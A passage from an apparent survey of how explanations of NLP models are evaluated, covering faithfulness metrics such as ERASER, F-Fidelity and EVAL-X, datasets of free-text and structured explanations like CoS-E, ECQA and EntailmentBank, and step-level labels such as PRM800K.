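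Classifiers trained this way lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. In return, they were up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared. Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset. These are LIME's scores for BERT, averaged over four rationale lengths:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on text with gaps |
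|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 |

On BoolQ, the score falls by nearly a third. Part of that difference was presumably a reaction to broken text, though the retrained classifier may also rely on different words.

Retraining classifiers on incomplete sentences can also change the ranking of methods. On SNLI, Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always determine the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME with ordinary classifiers (0.12 against 0.20) but worse with retrained ones (0.31 against 0.27). The confidence intervals do not overlap in either comparison. ERASER's rankings all come from ordinary classifiers, so they need the same check.

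Hase and colleagues conclude that once a classifier has had this training, researchers can safely search for the rationale with the best score. Their search method starts from ten random rationales and keeps any small change that improves the score. It beat LIME's comprehensiveness by up to 20.8 points. Even a simple search that tries random rationales and keeps the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. When a rationale is chosen to maximise a score, that score is not independent evidence of its faithfulness, so this advice depends on how well the score measures faithfulness. They also concede that their training may not remove all influence of the random seed.

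Hsia and colleagues are sceptical of such repairs in general. They argue that making the altered text familiar to the model removes one objection, but that nobody has yet given a positive reason to optimise the repaired score.

### A separate model for the test

Training on text with gaps changes the classifier that people will use, so it isn't possible if the classifier is already deployed or belongs to someone else. ROAR and its successors train another model just for the evaluation.

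In ROAR, the pattern of gaps that an explanation method leaves can reveal the label to the retrained model. If a method tends to remove the ends of positive reviews and the beginnings of negative ones, the model can learn to predict the label from the position of the gaps. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier on texts with random gaps, which don't depend on any explanation method. The same copy can be used to evaluate every method, while ROAR needs new models for each.

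F-Fidelity also limits how much the test removes. If the random gaps covered up to 10% of a text during fine-tuning, the test never removes more than 10%. Suppose the test would normally remove half of a 60-token rationale, chosen at random, from a 200-token text. That is 30 tokens, but the limit is 20, so it removes 20 random rationale tokens instead. It repeats this with new random choices and measures how often the prediction is still correct.

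To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made existing explanation methods worse in controlled steps by adding random changes, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovers this ranking significantly better than earlier scores on images, time series and text. They also show that the score can indicate how long the true explanation is, provided that the explanation method is faithful. That condition is hard to verify, because measuring faithfulness is the purpose of the score.

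F-Fidelity measures the fall in accuracy, whereas ERASER measures the fall in the probability of the predicted label, so F-Fidelity helps little in explaining why a classifier got a text wrong. Basu and Chakraborty add that the fine-tuned copy is not the deployed model. In their view, F-Fidelity shows whether a model would be faithful if it understood altered text, while an auditor needs to know about the model in use. They also say the fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset, though they are comparing it with their own method.

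EVAL-X, which Jethani and co-workers proposed in 2021, uses a separate model to detect explanations that merely encode the label. This evaluator is trained on randomly masked texts and then predicts the label from the rationale alone. If the model that selects rationales always marks "The" for positive reviews, the evaluator fails to predict the label because its training did not link that word to positive reviews.

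Hsia and colleagues easily got around this by taking the classifier's prediction and "explaining" it with the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, without looking at what the classifier had used. On Movie Reviews, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. That gap was just small enough for the explanations to pass as honest under their criterion of a 10% drop. Such an evaluator can show that the marked words support the label, but not that the classifier relied on them.

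### Softer removal and flexible lengths

ERASER's scores treat every token in the rationale alike, whether its importance is 0.9 or 0.2. Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023 to erase a random part of each token's vector instead, with the size of that part depending on the token's importance. To measure comprehensiveness, a token with an importance of 0.4 would lose about 40% of the numbers in its vector, and to measure sufficiency it would keep about 40%. This uses more of the information in the importance scores and needs no retraining. However, the classifier was not trained on partly erased vectors, so the objection about unfamiliar input still applies.

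Rationale length is another arbitrary choice. In ICE's tests on German reviews, GPT-2's attention did worse than chance when the rationale was 10% of the text (a 47.2% win rate) and clearly better than chance when it was half (66.6%). ERASER's average over five lengths hides this kind of change. Kamp and co-workers suggested in 2023 that the length should vary from sentence to sentence, depending on how the importance scores rise and fall along it. A sentence with two sharp peaks would get a shorter rationale than one with many. They mainly studied how well explanation methods agree with each other and with people, so their work does not show that flexible lengths make the faithfulness scores more accurate.

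Basu and Chakraborty report that Zaman and Srivastava found in 2025 that no single faithfulness metric works across all tasks. ICE's own results are consistent with this. With deletion, attention beat gradients for all seven models on SST-2, but the win rate for Llama 3.1's gradients rose from 46.0% on SST-2 to 97.2% on e-SNLI, the highest in the English tests.

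## Datasets with free-text explanations

ERASER leaves out the written explanations in CoS-E and e-SNLI, but researchers have built many datasets around such explanations. In their survey, Wiegreffe and Marasović count 65 datasets with explanations, of which 24 have highlights, 27 have free-text explanations and 14 have structured explanations, which follow a fixed form such as a chain of facts. e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E appear under both highlights and free text, so there are 62 different entries. All but one of the datasets are in English.

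### What free text can add

One CommonsenseQA question asks what would not be true about a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The options are "punctured", "popular in america", "full of air", "gone" and "round", and the correct answer is "full of air". As with the question about pine trees, highlighting "a hole in it" leaves out the fact that leads to the answer. The written explanation in CoS-E supplies that fact: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it."

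Free text can also explain a label that depends on something missing from the input, such as the label for a comment that contains no personal attack. Wiegreffe and Marasović put e-SNLI's neutral pairs in the same group and advise researchers to check whether highlights can explain a label before collecting them.

Free text makes the quality of explanations harder to control. In version 1.11 of CoS-E, the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, appears with 529 different questions, nearly 5% of the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović think one worker probably wrote it each time. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about 20% of the explanations in that version come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the questions.

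### Advice on collecting explanations

The survey's main recommendations are:

- Publish the exact instructions or the interface, and say which requirements served only that project. e-SNLI's explanations had to make sense without the sentence pair, but a good explanation need not.
- Run a pilot to see how people naturally explain the task. If their explanations share a pattern, build it into the form instead of deleting explanations that look like templates.
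- Have other workers judge the first drafts or, better, edit them.
- Teach workers the task, and ask whether they agree with a label before they explain it. Someone who doubts the label can only guess at the reason.
- Use many workers, and collect several explanations for each item where more than one is reasonable.
- Collect explanations of why the other answers are wrong, and keep the bad explanations as negative examples.

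Much of this advice comes from related fields. For example, the evidence for editing comes from a study of an inference dataset, where sentences that workers revised contained fewer accidental clues to the label than sentences written from scratch. Few creators of explanation datasets had used even a second round of judging, so there was little direct evidence that these steps improve explanations.

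### ECQA

ECQA (2021), by Aggarwal and co-workers, was partly a response to CoS-E's faults. Its questions come from CommonsenseQA (2018), a set of 12,247 questions generated with ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts. It covers the same 10,962 questions as CoS-E version 1.11, but its annotators had to justify the correct option and explain why each of the others was wrong.

One question asks what you are waiting alongside when you are in a reception area. The answer is "people", and the wrong options are "motel", "chair", "hospital" and "hotels". CoS-E's explanation just rearranges the question: "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area". ECQA's explanation says that people wait in reception areas and rules out the other options: "You cant wait along with a motel, hotel, chair or a hospital."

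For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, crowdworkers compared explanations from ECQA and CoS-E on 120 questions. They judged that 85.8% of ECQA's explanations added background knowledge, against 30.0% of CoS-E's. In another test, they compared each explanation with a sentence that only restated the question with its answer and, for ECQA, the wrong options. They preferred ECQA's explanation 73% of the time. For CoS-E, they rejected both the explanation and the sentence 92% of the time.

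ECQA's explanations also reveal more about the answer than CoS-E's. Given the explanation and the options but not the question, people chose the right answer 78% of the time with ECQA and 43% with CoS-E. Sentence order also reveals the answer, because every ECQA explanation begins with the correct option. When the language model T5 had seen 5% of the explanations in training, it answered 93.94% of test questions correctly with the explanations in their original order and 76.66% with the sentences shuffled.

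*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) raises a different objection, that people do not need a computer to answer commonsense questions. ECQA can show whether a model has some piece of everyday knowledge, but it is therefore poorly suited to testing whether explanations help people make decisions.

### Explanations about pictures

SNLI's premises are photo captions, so a program can replace each premise with its photo and keep the hypothesis, the label and e-SNLI's explanation. This produces a large dataset with little effort, but the workers who wrote the hypotheses never saw the photos. For example, one premise reads "A man and woman getting married", and the hypothesis places them inside a church. The label is "neutral" because the caption doesn't say where the wedding is. But another caption of the same photo mentions an "open air wedding", so the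 label should be "contradiction" when the photo is the premise.

*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) corrected labels in the neutral class, which had the most errors, and added human-written explanations. *e-ViL* (2021) introduced a larger dataset, also called e-SNLI-VE, which combines e-SNLI's explanations with the photos. It filtered the training data automatically and relabeled the validation and test sets by hand. The explanations may still not fit the photos, because workers wrote them about captions, and a photo may support the label for a different reason.

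### Other subjects

The survey's other free-text datasets vary widely in size and origin:

| Dataset or creators | Task | Who supplied the explanations | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and co-workers | Algebra word problems | Automatic collection and crowdworkers | About 101,000 |
| SBIC | Social bias in text | Crowdworkers | 48,923 |
| BDD-X | Actions of a self-driving car | Crowdworkers | About 26,000 |
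| LIAR-PLUS | Fact-checking | Automatic collection | 12,836 |
| PubHealth | Fact-checking | Automatic collection | 11,832 |
| Jansen and co-workers | School science exams | The researchers | 363 |

Explanations can be collected automatically where people already write them for their jobs. LIAR-PLUS uses the concluding paragraphs of published fact-checks, so its explanations are much longer than the one or two sentences typical of other datasets. These paragraphs were written for newspaper readers and similar audiences, not to record which words decided a label. The only legal dataset in the survey, on alleged violations of the law, has whole paragraphs marked as rationales but no written explanations.

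### Comparing words with a reference

The simplest way to score a written explanation is to compare it with a human one, usually with BLEU. BLEU penalises explanations that are worded differently from the human one. It also handles wrong predictions badly, as the overlap scores for highlights do. Hase and colleagues point out that when a classifier predicts the wrong label, BLEU favours an explanation that argues for the correct one.

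Schuff and colleagues reviewed the few studies that compare automatic scores with people's ratings of written explanations. In one, the *e-ViL* team tested ten automatic scores on three visual datasets, and the best had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings. In another, on explanations of Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilities), the best of eleven scores reached 0.39. Human ratings of clarity and informativeness in that study had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so they were consistent enough for a good automatic score to have done much better.

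Schuff and colleagues' own experiment used HotpotQA, where systems answer questions and select supporting sentences, so it tests overlap scores for selected sentences and not for free text. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5. For the score that ranks systems on HotpotQA's leaderboard, the correlation fell over time from moderately positive to negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as another case of Goodhart's law, but the decline is weak evidence for it because each twelve-month period contained only some of the ten systems and only five people rated each system.

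### Asking people

Human ratings avoid the problem of wording, but they measure plausibility and depend on what raters see alongside the explanation. When crowdworkers compared explanations for 120 questions, they judged that 85.8% of ECQA's explanations added background knowledge when shown next to CoS-E's. That share fell to 62.6% when ECQA's explanations for the same questions were shown next to ones generated by T5. CoS-E's share rose from 30.0% to 45.8% when its explanations were shown next to T5's instead of ECQA's.

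People also give higher ratings to explanations that state the answer. Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations for 200 test examples from each of CoS-E and e-SNLI. The best predictor of a high rating was whether a T5 model could recover the answer from the explanation alone. Schuff and colleagues point to another problem, citing a study of decision aids in which people preferred the system they made worse decisions with.

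### Predicting the model's answer

Hase and colleagues propose judging an explanation by its use to an observer who wants to predict what the model will answer. This property is called simulatability. An explanation that simply names the answer would score perfectly, so they correct for leakage in four steps:

1. Train an observer, another T5 model, to predict the first model's answers. During training, hide either the input or the explanation at random so that the observer learns to use both.
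2. Show the observer only the explanation. If it predicts the answer, count the explanation as leaking.
3. In the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, calculate how much the explanation raises the observer's accuracy over the input alone.
4. Average the two gains, giving each group equal weight.

LAS = ½ · (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. In that group, the observer predicts 60 answers correctly from the input alone and 76 with the explanation, a gain of 20 percentage points. In the other 20 cases, it predicts 10 correctly without the explanation and 9 with it, a loss of 5 points. The overall gain is 15 points, but LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (20 − 5)/2, or 7.5.

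Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four ways of using T5. The CoS-E results are for version 1.0.

| Source of the explanation | BLEU, e-SNLI | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| One explanation for each possible answer, then a classifier | 20.94 | 6.74 | 10.32 |
| One network that explains the answer it chose | 19.41 | 4.34 | −1.31 |
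| One explanation from the input, then a classifier | 19.96 | 0.55 | 3.76 |
| One network that explains without using its answer | 19.54 | −15.83 | −7.07 |

The four BLEU scores on e-SNLI are almost the same, while LAS ranges from −15.83 to 6.74, so BLEU does not identify explanations that mislead an observer. The best method's LAS is not reliably higher than that of human explanations, since its margin of error on e-SNLI is about 4.5 points.

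By the observer's test, about 97% of e-SNLI's human explanations leak, so with equal weighting the remaining 3% determine half of their score. The observer is also a poor substitute for a person in some cases. When three of the researchers did the observer's job on 600 examples, their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with T5's (rank correlation 0.53), but the gains on individual examples agreed much less (0.29).

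*REV* (2022) describes a later measure that uses information theory to estimate how much an explanation adds about the label beyond a sentence that only restates the input and the label. The paper tests it on CoS-E, ECQA, e-SNLI and QuaRTz. QuaRTz pairs each question with a general fact that does not name the answer. For a question about whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, the fact is that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume.

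In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) trained simple linear classifiers to find words in the input that count for or against a label, then checked which of them the language model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned when explaining its answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones when it was right than when it was wrong. This may be weak evidence about its reasoning, because "supporting" and "contradicting" refer to the linear classifier's label. If the classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, an explanation that defends DeepSeek-R1's answer will tend to use contradicting words.

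### GPT-3 against crowdworkers

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, tested whether a language model could replace the crowdworkers who write explanations. They gave GPT-3 between 8 and 24 examples of explained answers, followed by a new question with its correct answer, and had it write the explanation. The examples came from the dataset in one version of the test, and the researchers wrote them in the other. For 250 items per dataset, three crowdworkers compared GPT-3's explanation with the dataset's own.

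| Dataset | Examples from the dataset: GPT-3 preferred / tie / human preferred | Examples by the researchers: GPT-3 preferred / tie / human preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% / 34.9% / 20.3% | 78.9% / 13.9% / 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% / 12.9% / 52.7% | 45.7% / 9.7% / 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% / 11.6% / 63.6% | 40.7% / 9.7% / 49.6% |

With the better examples in its prompt, GPT-3 wrote explanations that crowdworkers judged much better than those in CoS-E and about as good as those in ECQA. With poor examples, it copied their faults, such as the typo in "rivers flow trough valleys". Agreement between the crowdworkers was low to moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.2 and 0.5.

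Despite these preferences, GPT-3's explanations added less new information than ECQA's on the commonsense questions, averaging 0.1 compared with 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Crowdworkers' overall judgement of whether an explanation was acceptable barely correlated with whether it added new information (0.05) and correlated more with its grammar (0.31). GPT-3 was also given the correct answer, so its explanations justify that answer rather than a prediction of its own.

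All three workers accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for the commonsense questions and 31.5% of those for SNLI pairs. When Wiegreffe and colleagues generated four more explanations per item, all three workers accepted at least one of the five for 79.5% of the commonsense questions and 51.2% of the SNLI pairs. They therefore trained a filter on the workers' yes-or-no judgements to pick out the good explanations. Judging explanations is quicker and cheaper than writing them, and several people can check each one. This version of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, was not trained to follow instructions, so current models would probably do better in the same comparison.

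### Do explanations help in training?

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* reports experiments in which T5 learned to answer CommonsenseQA questions with human explanations for all, some or none of the training questions. These are the accuracies for all and none, with ECQA's sentences shuffled:

| Explanations in training | Question alone | Question and CoS-E explanation | Question and ECQA explanation |
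|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.00% | 46.11% | 54.95% |
| CoS-E | 48.24% | 78.46% | 64.46% |
| ECQA | 38.08% | 67.32% | 96.56% |

Training with explanations made T5 worse at answering questions that came without them. The large gains occur only when the test question comes with an explanation written by someone who knows the answer, and no real user could supply one.

The paper's best-known figure is a 47% improvement in accuracy from including only 5% of CoS-E's explanations in training. It covers the 59 test questions whose explanations add knowledge without leaking the answer, where accuracy rose from 40.68% to 59.89%. The baseline model had seen no explanations in training, and giving it explanations at test time lowered its accuracy over all questions by about 11 points, so part of the gain may come from the model getting used to the format.

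The same experiments compared human explanations with ones generated by T5. The two were similarly useful for training. When the test questions came with human explanations from ECQA, a model trained on T5's explanations answered 93.37% correctly, compared with 96.56% for one trained on human explanations. T5's explanations were much less useful at test time, when accuracy with them was about 45%, below the 57% for questions alone. T5 generated its explanations without being given the answers, while the human writers knew them, so the gap reflects this difference as much as the quality of the explanations.

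Zhu and colleagues found that training on GPT-3.5's explanations often lowered accuracy. They did not test human ones, which would have cost too much for 20,000 examples per dataset, so their results do not show whether human explanations would have done better. The losses probably did not come from weak writing by GPT-3.5, since the researchers kept only explanations that led to the right answer, and explanations from two stronger models also lowered accuracy on some tasks.

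To predict when explanations help, they estimated each task's difficulty by the average length of the explanations that the untrained LLaMA-2 model writes for it:

change in accuracy = 0.0029 × length − 0.5567

By this formula, explanations raise accuracy on tasks where their average length exceeds about 192 and lower it on tasks where they are shorter. The formula is a rough fit to a small number of tasks, but it matches the large gains on mathematics, where the answer takes several steps. Explanations also made the trained models' confidence a better guide to their accuracy on 12 of the study's 18 datasets, including some where accuracy fell.

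## Datasets with structured explanations

A structured explanation follows a fixed form that the annotator fills in. The form might be a list of facts from a given collection, a tree in which every conclusion names the statements it follows from, or a set of links between a question and a passage. Because the parts are separate, a person or a program can check them one at a time, which is hard with a paragraph of free text. However, some reasoning doesn't fit the form.

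### Sets and chains of facts

*WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) explains 1,680 multiple-choice science questions from American elementary schools. Each explanation is a set of about six sentences, each a row in one of 62 tables covering relations such as "is a kind of" or "causes". Explanations share rows; for example, "an animal is a kind of organism" appears in 89 of them.

Every sentence must share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence in the explanation, so that a program can draw the explanation as a connected graph. Annotators also gave each sentence one of four roles. One question asks what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the answer is that liquid water becomes water vapor. Its explanation includes these sentences:

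| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Central | States the principle that the question tests | Boiling means changing from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy. |
| Grounding | Connects the principle to the question's example | Water is a kind of liquid. |
| Background | Adds useful but unnecessary detail | Matter is made of molecules. |
| Lexical glue | Connects two words | To add means to increase. |

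Lexical glue is needed only because of the rule about shared words. Annotators wrote for a reader who knew no more than a five-year-old, so the other sentences supply the kind of everyday knowledge that highlights in CoS-E leave out.

Each WorldTree annotator needed about 60 hours of training. An explanation then took 5 to 10 minutes to build and about 5 more to review. Jansen and colleagues give no agreement figure because two annotators can write different correct explanations. Instead, every explanation went through four review passes, one by a second annotator. The researchers started with 2,201 questions but left out those that did not suit the tables, such as questions that needed spatial or mathematical knowledge. A second version of WorldTree has about 4,400 questions.

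Collecting explanations is cheaper when a program proposes them and people judge them. In *Learning to Explain*, Jhamtani and Clark (2020) did this for QASC, a set of about 10,000 science questions whose answers each follow from two facts. For every question, a search program picked up to ten pairs of facts from a collection of 17 million sentences, favouring facts that shared words with each other and with the question and answer. Three Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each pair justified the answer.

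The result, eQASC, has 98,780 chains, of which about 26% are valid. One valid chain combines the facts that static electricity can cause sparks and that sparks can start a forest fire to explain why static electricity can cause a forest fire. An invalid one combines the facts that whales eat krill and plankton and that sponges contain microscopic animals, which do not explain why sponges eat krill and plankton.

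Pairs of workers gave the same verdict 74% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators, was only 0.37. Jhamtani and Clark counted chains without a majority verdict as invalid, so some chains labeled invalid may be sound.

### Trees of inferences

A WorldTree explanation lists facts but does not show which of them combine to give which conclusion. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism of rationales, using ERASER as its example. The paper's dataset, EntailmentBank, has 1,840 trees for school science questions. The root of each tree is the question and its answer, rewritten as one statement. The leaves are facts, mostly from WorldTree, and each statement in between is a conclusion that a person would typically infer from the statements directly below it.

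A model trained on EntailmentBank wrote the following tree, shortened here, to explain why cheese will not melt in a fridge:

- Fact A: Something in a cold place stays cold.
- Fact B: Refrigerators cool things.
- Fact C: The cheese is in the refrigerator.
- Fact D: Cold objects do not melt in the cold.
- A and B → E: Something in a refrigerator stays cold.
- E and C → F: The cheese stays cold.
- F and D → The cheese will not melt.

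Three trained students built the trees with a drag-and-drop tool that suggested likely facts. They usually worked up from the leaves and could add facts missing from the collection. Another annotator then reviewed each step. A tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, but half the trees have only one or two steps.

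### Links between question and passage

Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, designed a form for questions whose answers are stated in a Wikipedia passage. One question asks how many seats there are in the University of Michigan stadium. The explanation has four parts:

1. The annotator selects one sentence that answers the question, "Its official capacity is 107,601."
2. The annotator marks the answer, "107,601".
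3. The annotator links phrases that refer to the same thing, here "Its" in the sentence and "university of michigan stadium" in the question.
4. A program replaces the linked phrases with X and the answer with a placeholder. This leaves the pattern that "X's official capacity is ANSWER" settles "how many seats in X".

The third part records what words like "it" refer to, which FEVER's evidence sentences don't show. It also covers references that the sentence only implies. For example, if a passage about a talent show says that someone "was announced as the winner", the annotator can record which season she won. Only 12% of the linked pairs in a sample of 100 had identical wording, so exact word matching would find few of the links.

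The fourth part makes explicit the knowledge that the answer depends on, but does not justify it. For example, the explanation states that a stadium's official capacity is its number of seats but gives no argument for this.

Three of the researchers annotated 7,638 training and 1,353 development examples, of which 6,173 have a full explanation. The others either lacked a correct short answer or did not fit the form, usually because the answer depended on several sentences. Among questions with a correct short answer, 77% fit. On 100 shared examples, the annotators agreed about 74% of the time on whether an example fit. Where two of them thought it did, their links matched with an F1 of 84.1%.

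Lamm and colleagues also tested whether the links help people notice wrong answers. They showed 354 people correct and incorrect answers from a question-answering system and asked them to judge each one:

| What people saw | Judgements that were right | F1 for spotting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.5% | 57.6 |
| Answer and highlighted sentence | 69.7% | 60.9 |
| Answer, sentence and links | 70.2% | 62.5 |

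Most of the gain came from the highlighted sentence, which is an ordinary rationale. The researchers also made the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons this way, so the study does not show how useful automatically generated links would be.

### Scoring the parts

Structured explanations are scored at three levels. Fact scores measure whether the model chose the same facts as the annotator, and link scores measure whether it connected them in the same way. For EntailmentBank, a step counts as correct only if it uses exactly the same inputs as a step in the annotator's tree. The third score, for the whole tree, is 1 if all the facts, steps and intermediate conclusions are correct, and 0 otherwise. Because conclusions can differ in wording, BLEURT, a trained similarity model, is used to determine whether two of them match.

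All of these scores can penalise a valid explanation that differs from the annotator's. If the annotator's tree for the cheese question had combined E, C and D in a single step, the model's tree above would still get a perfect fact score, because it uses the same four facts. But only one of its three steps would match one of the annotator's two, giving a step F1 of 0.4 and a whole-tree score of 0, although both trees are valid.

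Dalvi and colleagues trained T5 on three versions of the task. It received either just the right facts, the right facts among distractors (30 sentences in all), or 25 sentences that a search program had found in the full collection. These were the results in 2021:

| What the model received | Facts, F1 | Steps, F1 | Whole tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right facts | 99.0 | 51.5 | 35.3% |
| The right facts and distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 25.6% |
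| Search results | 39.9 | 7.4 | 2.9% |

With distractors, the model got 79.3% of one-step trees completely right but none with five or more steps. The scores in the last row are low partly because the search found only 66.1% of the necessary facts. When Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 trees from the easiest version by hand, they accepted 58%, so the automatic score missed more than a third of the valid trees.

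The problem is worse for WorldTree because its explanations have more facts and no fixed order. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives an example about soil erosion after trees are cleared. The annotator explained that roots inhibit erosion and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model explained that tree roots reduce erosion and that more deforestation means more erosion. The model's explanation scored zero because it shared no fact with the annotator's.

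To measure how much WorldTree omits, three experienced science teachers rated 126,000 question-fact pairs. They found about 80,600 relevant facts missing from the original explanations, roughly four times as many as those explanations contained. The teachers' kappa was only 0.46, mostly because they set the boundaries between neighbouring grades of relevance differently.

Even with these ratings, automatic scores remained too low. For 50 questions, Jansen, Smith and colleagues compared the automatic verdict on whether an explanation was complete with a manual one:

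| Model | Complete by the automatic score | Complete by manual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Text generator (T5) | 10% | 44% |
| Fact ranker (BERT) | 36% | 72% |
| Hand-written patterns | 21% | 44% |

The hand-written patterns scored twice as high as T5 on the automatic measure, but the two scored about the same in the manual judgements. An automatic score can therefore be wrong about which of two systems is better, as well as about how good each one is. One of the researchers made the manual judgements, but a teacher who repeated them agreed on 89%.

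Collecting several explanations for each question reduces the problem for short chains. On eQASC, a BERT classifier identified valid chains with an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the search program's ranking. The classifier's top-ranked chain was valid for 55% of the questions. No system could have exceeded 76%, because the search found no valid chain for the other 24%. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) contrasts this 76% with the 90% accuracy that models reached on QASC questions, and concludes that explaining is harder than answering. The comparison is unfair because the 76% is the limit of one search procedure, and every QASC question has at least one valid chain by design.

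### Later results and uses

Later systems for EntailmentBank mostly built trees one step at a time. *METGEN* (2022) has separate modules for different kinds of inference and considers several partial trees at once. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that searches for new facts before each step, and reports a gain of around 300% in overall correctness. If that refers to the version with search, where the baseline was 2.9%, the new score would be about 12%. These results are weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than T5.

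Some recent work uses the trees for other purposes or replaces human annotators with language models. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) splits EntailmentBank's trees into single steps to test how well programs translate sentences into formal logic. In *ARCHE* (2025), language models build reasoning trees for the introductions of scientific papers and make a second attempt when automatic checks find a fault in a tree.

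### Judging steps instead of writing them

Language models now write step-by-step solutions, so people can judge each step instead of writing an explanation. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators labeled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

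In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. The model uses x for the numerator, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and gets 5x = 6x − 14. If its next step were "So x = 7", the labeler would mark that step negative, because x is 14. In most of the data, labeling stops at the first negative step.

Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one way of reaching it. A valid but unusual step can therefore still get a positive label, which avoids the main weakness of the scores for trees. Candidate labelers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

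The solutions are not typical of the model's work because Lightman and colleagues mostly chose ones that had a wrong final answer but were rated highly by their checking model at the time. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labeled steps are correct.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used human labels of whether each solution step was correct to train a model that scores solutions and picks the best of many attempts. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two trained models learned from different solutions, so the gap between them may not come only from the step labels. Training on steps also did better in a smaller comparison on identical solutions, but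 a large model, not people, supplied those step labels.

Step labels, like the overlap scores for highlights, measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. PRM800K also doesn't record which earlier steps a step depends on.

Newer datasets restore some of this structure. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three annotators split each step of a model's solution to a logic puzzle into a premise and a conclusion. One of their five categories covers steps that reach a correct conclusion from a flawed premise, a flaw that a correct-or-incorrect label could hide. *ReasoningLens* (2026) has 130 examples in which reviewers verified the errors and the links between steps. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so naturally occurring ones may be harder to locate.

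Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, extended step labels to reasoning about a given text, using solutions from ten models. Each step has a verdict, an error category and a written explanation. They call a step "faithful" if the text and the earlier reasoning support it. This differs from faithfulness to the model's own workings.

Other researchers have language models do the labeling and people check a sample:

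- In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a person agreed with GPT's choice of the first wrong step in 93.9% of 180 cases. The person saw GPT's choice before judging, which probably raised agreement.
- In *PRO-Step* (2026), which labels the steps of systems that search for information, the research team's labels matched a model's 84% of the time on 50 examples. A separate audit, apparently by a stronger model, gave a kappa of 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps.

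The kappa of 0.12 is the most worrying figure, because the reasoning steps are the part that most resembles an explanation. But they made up only a tenth of that audit.

In mathematics, software can check reasoning without relying on human or model judgement. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a formal language in which software can verify a proof, and uses them to train a model that checks proofs in ordinary language. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, not just one that matches an annotator's. This approach would be much harder to apply to everyday reasoning, because someone would first have to state the relevant facts in formal terms.

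### The three forms compared

| | Highlights | Free-text explanations | Structured explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to collect | Low for short texts; 20 to 30 minutes to mark all the evidence in a long document | Usually a sentence or two per item, but quality is hard to control | 10 to 20 minutes per item after training; less if people only judge candidates |
| Can it express missing knowledge? | No | Yes, but annotators often leave it out | Yes in WorldTree and EntailmentBank; mostly not in QED |
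| What can a program check? | Overlap with human marks; the effect of removing the words | Similarity of wording; whether the explanation gives away the label | Facts, links and whole trees against a reference; full validity only in formal languages |
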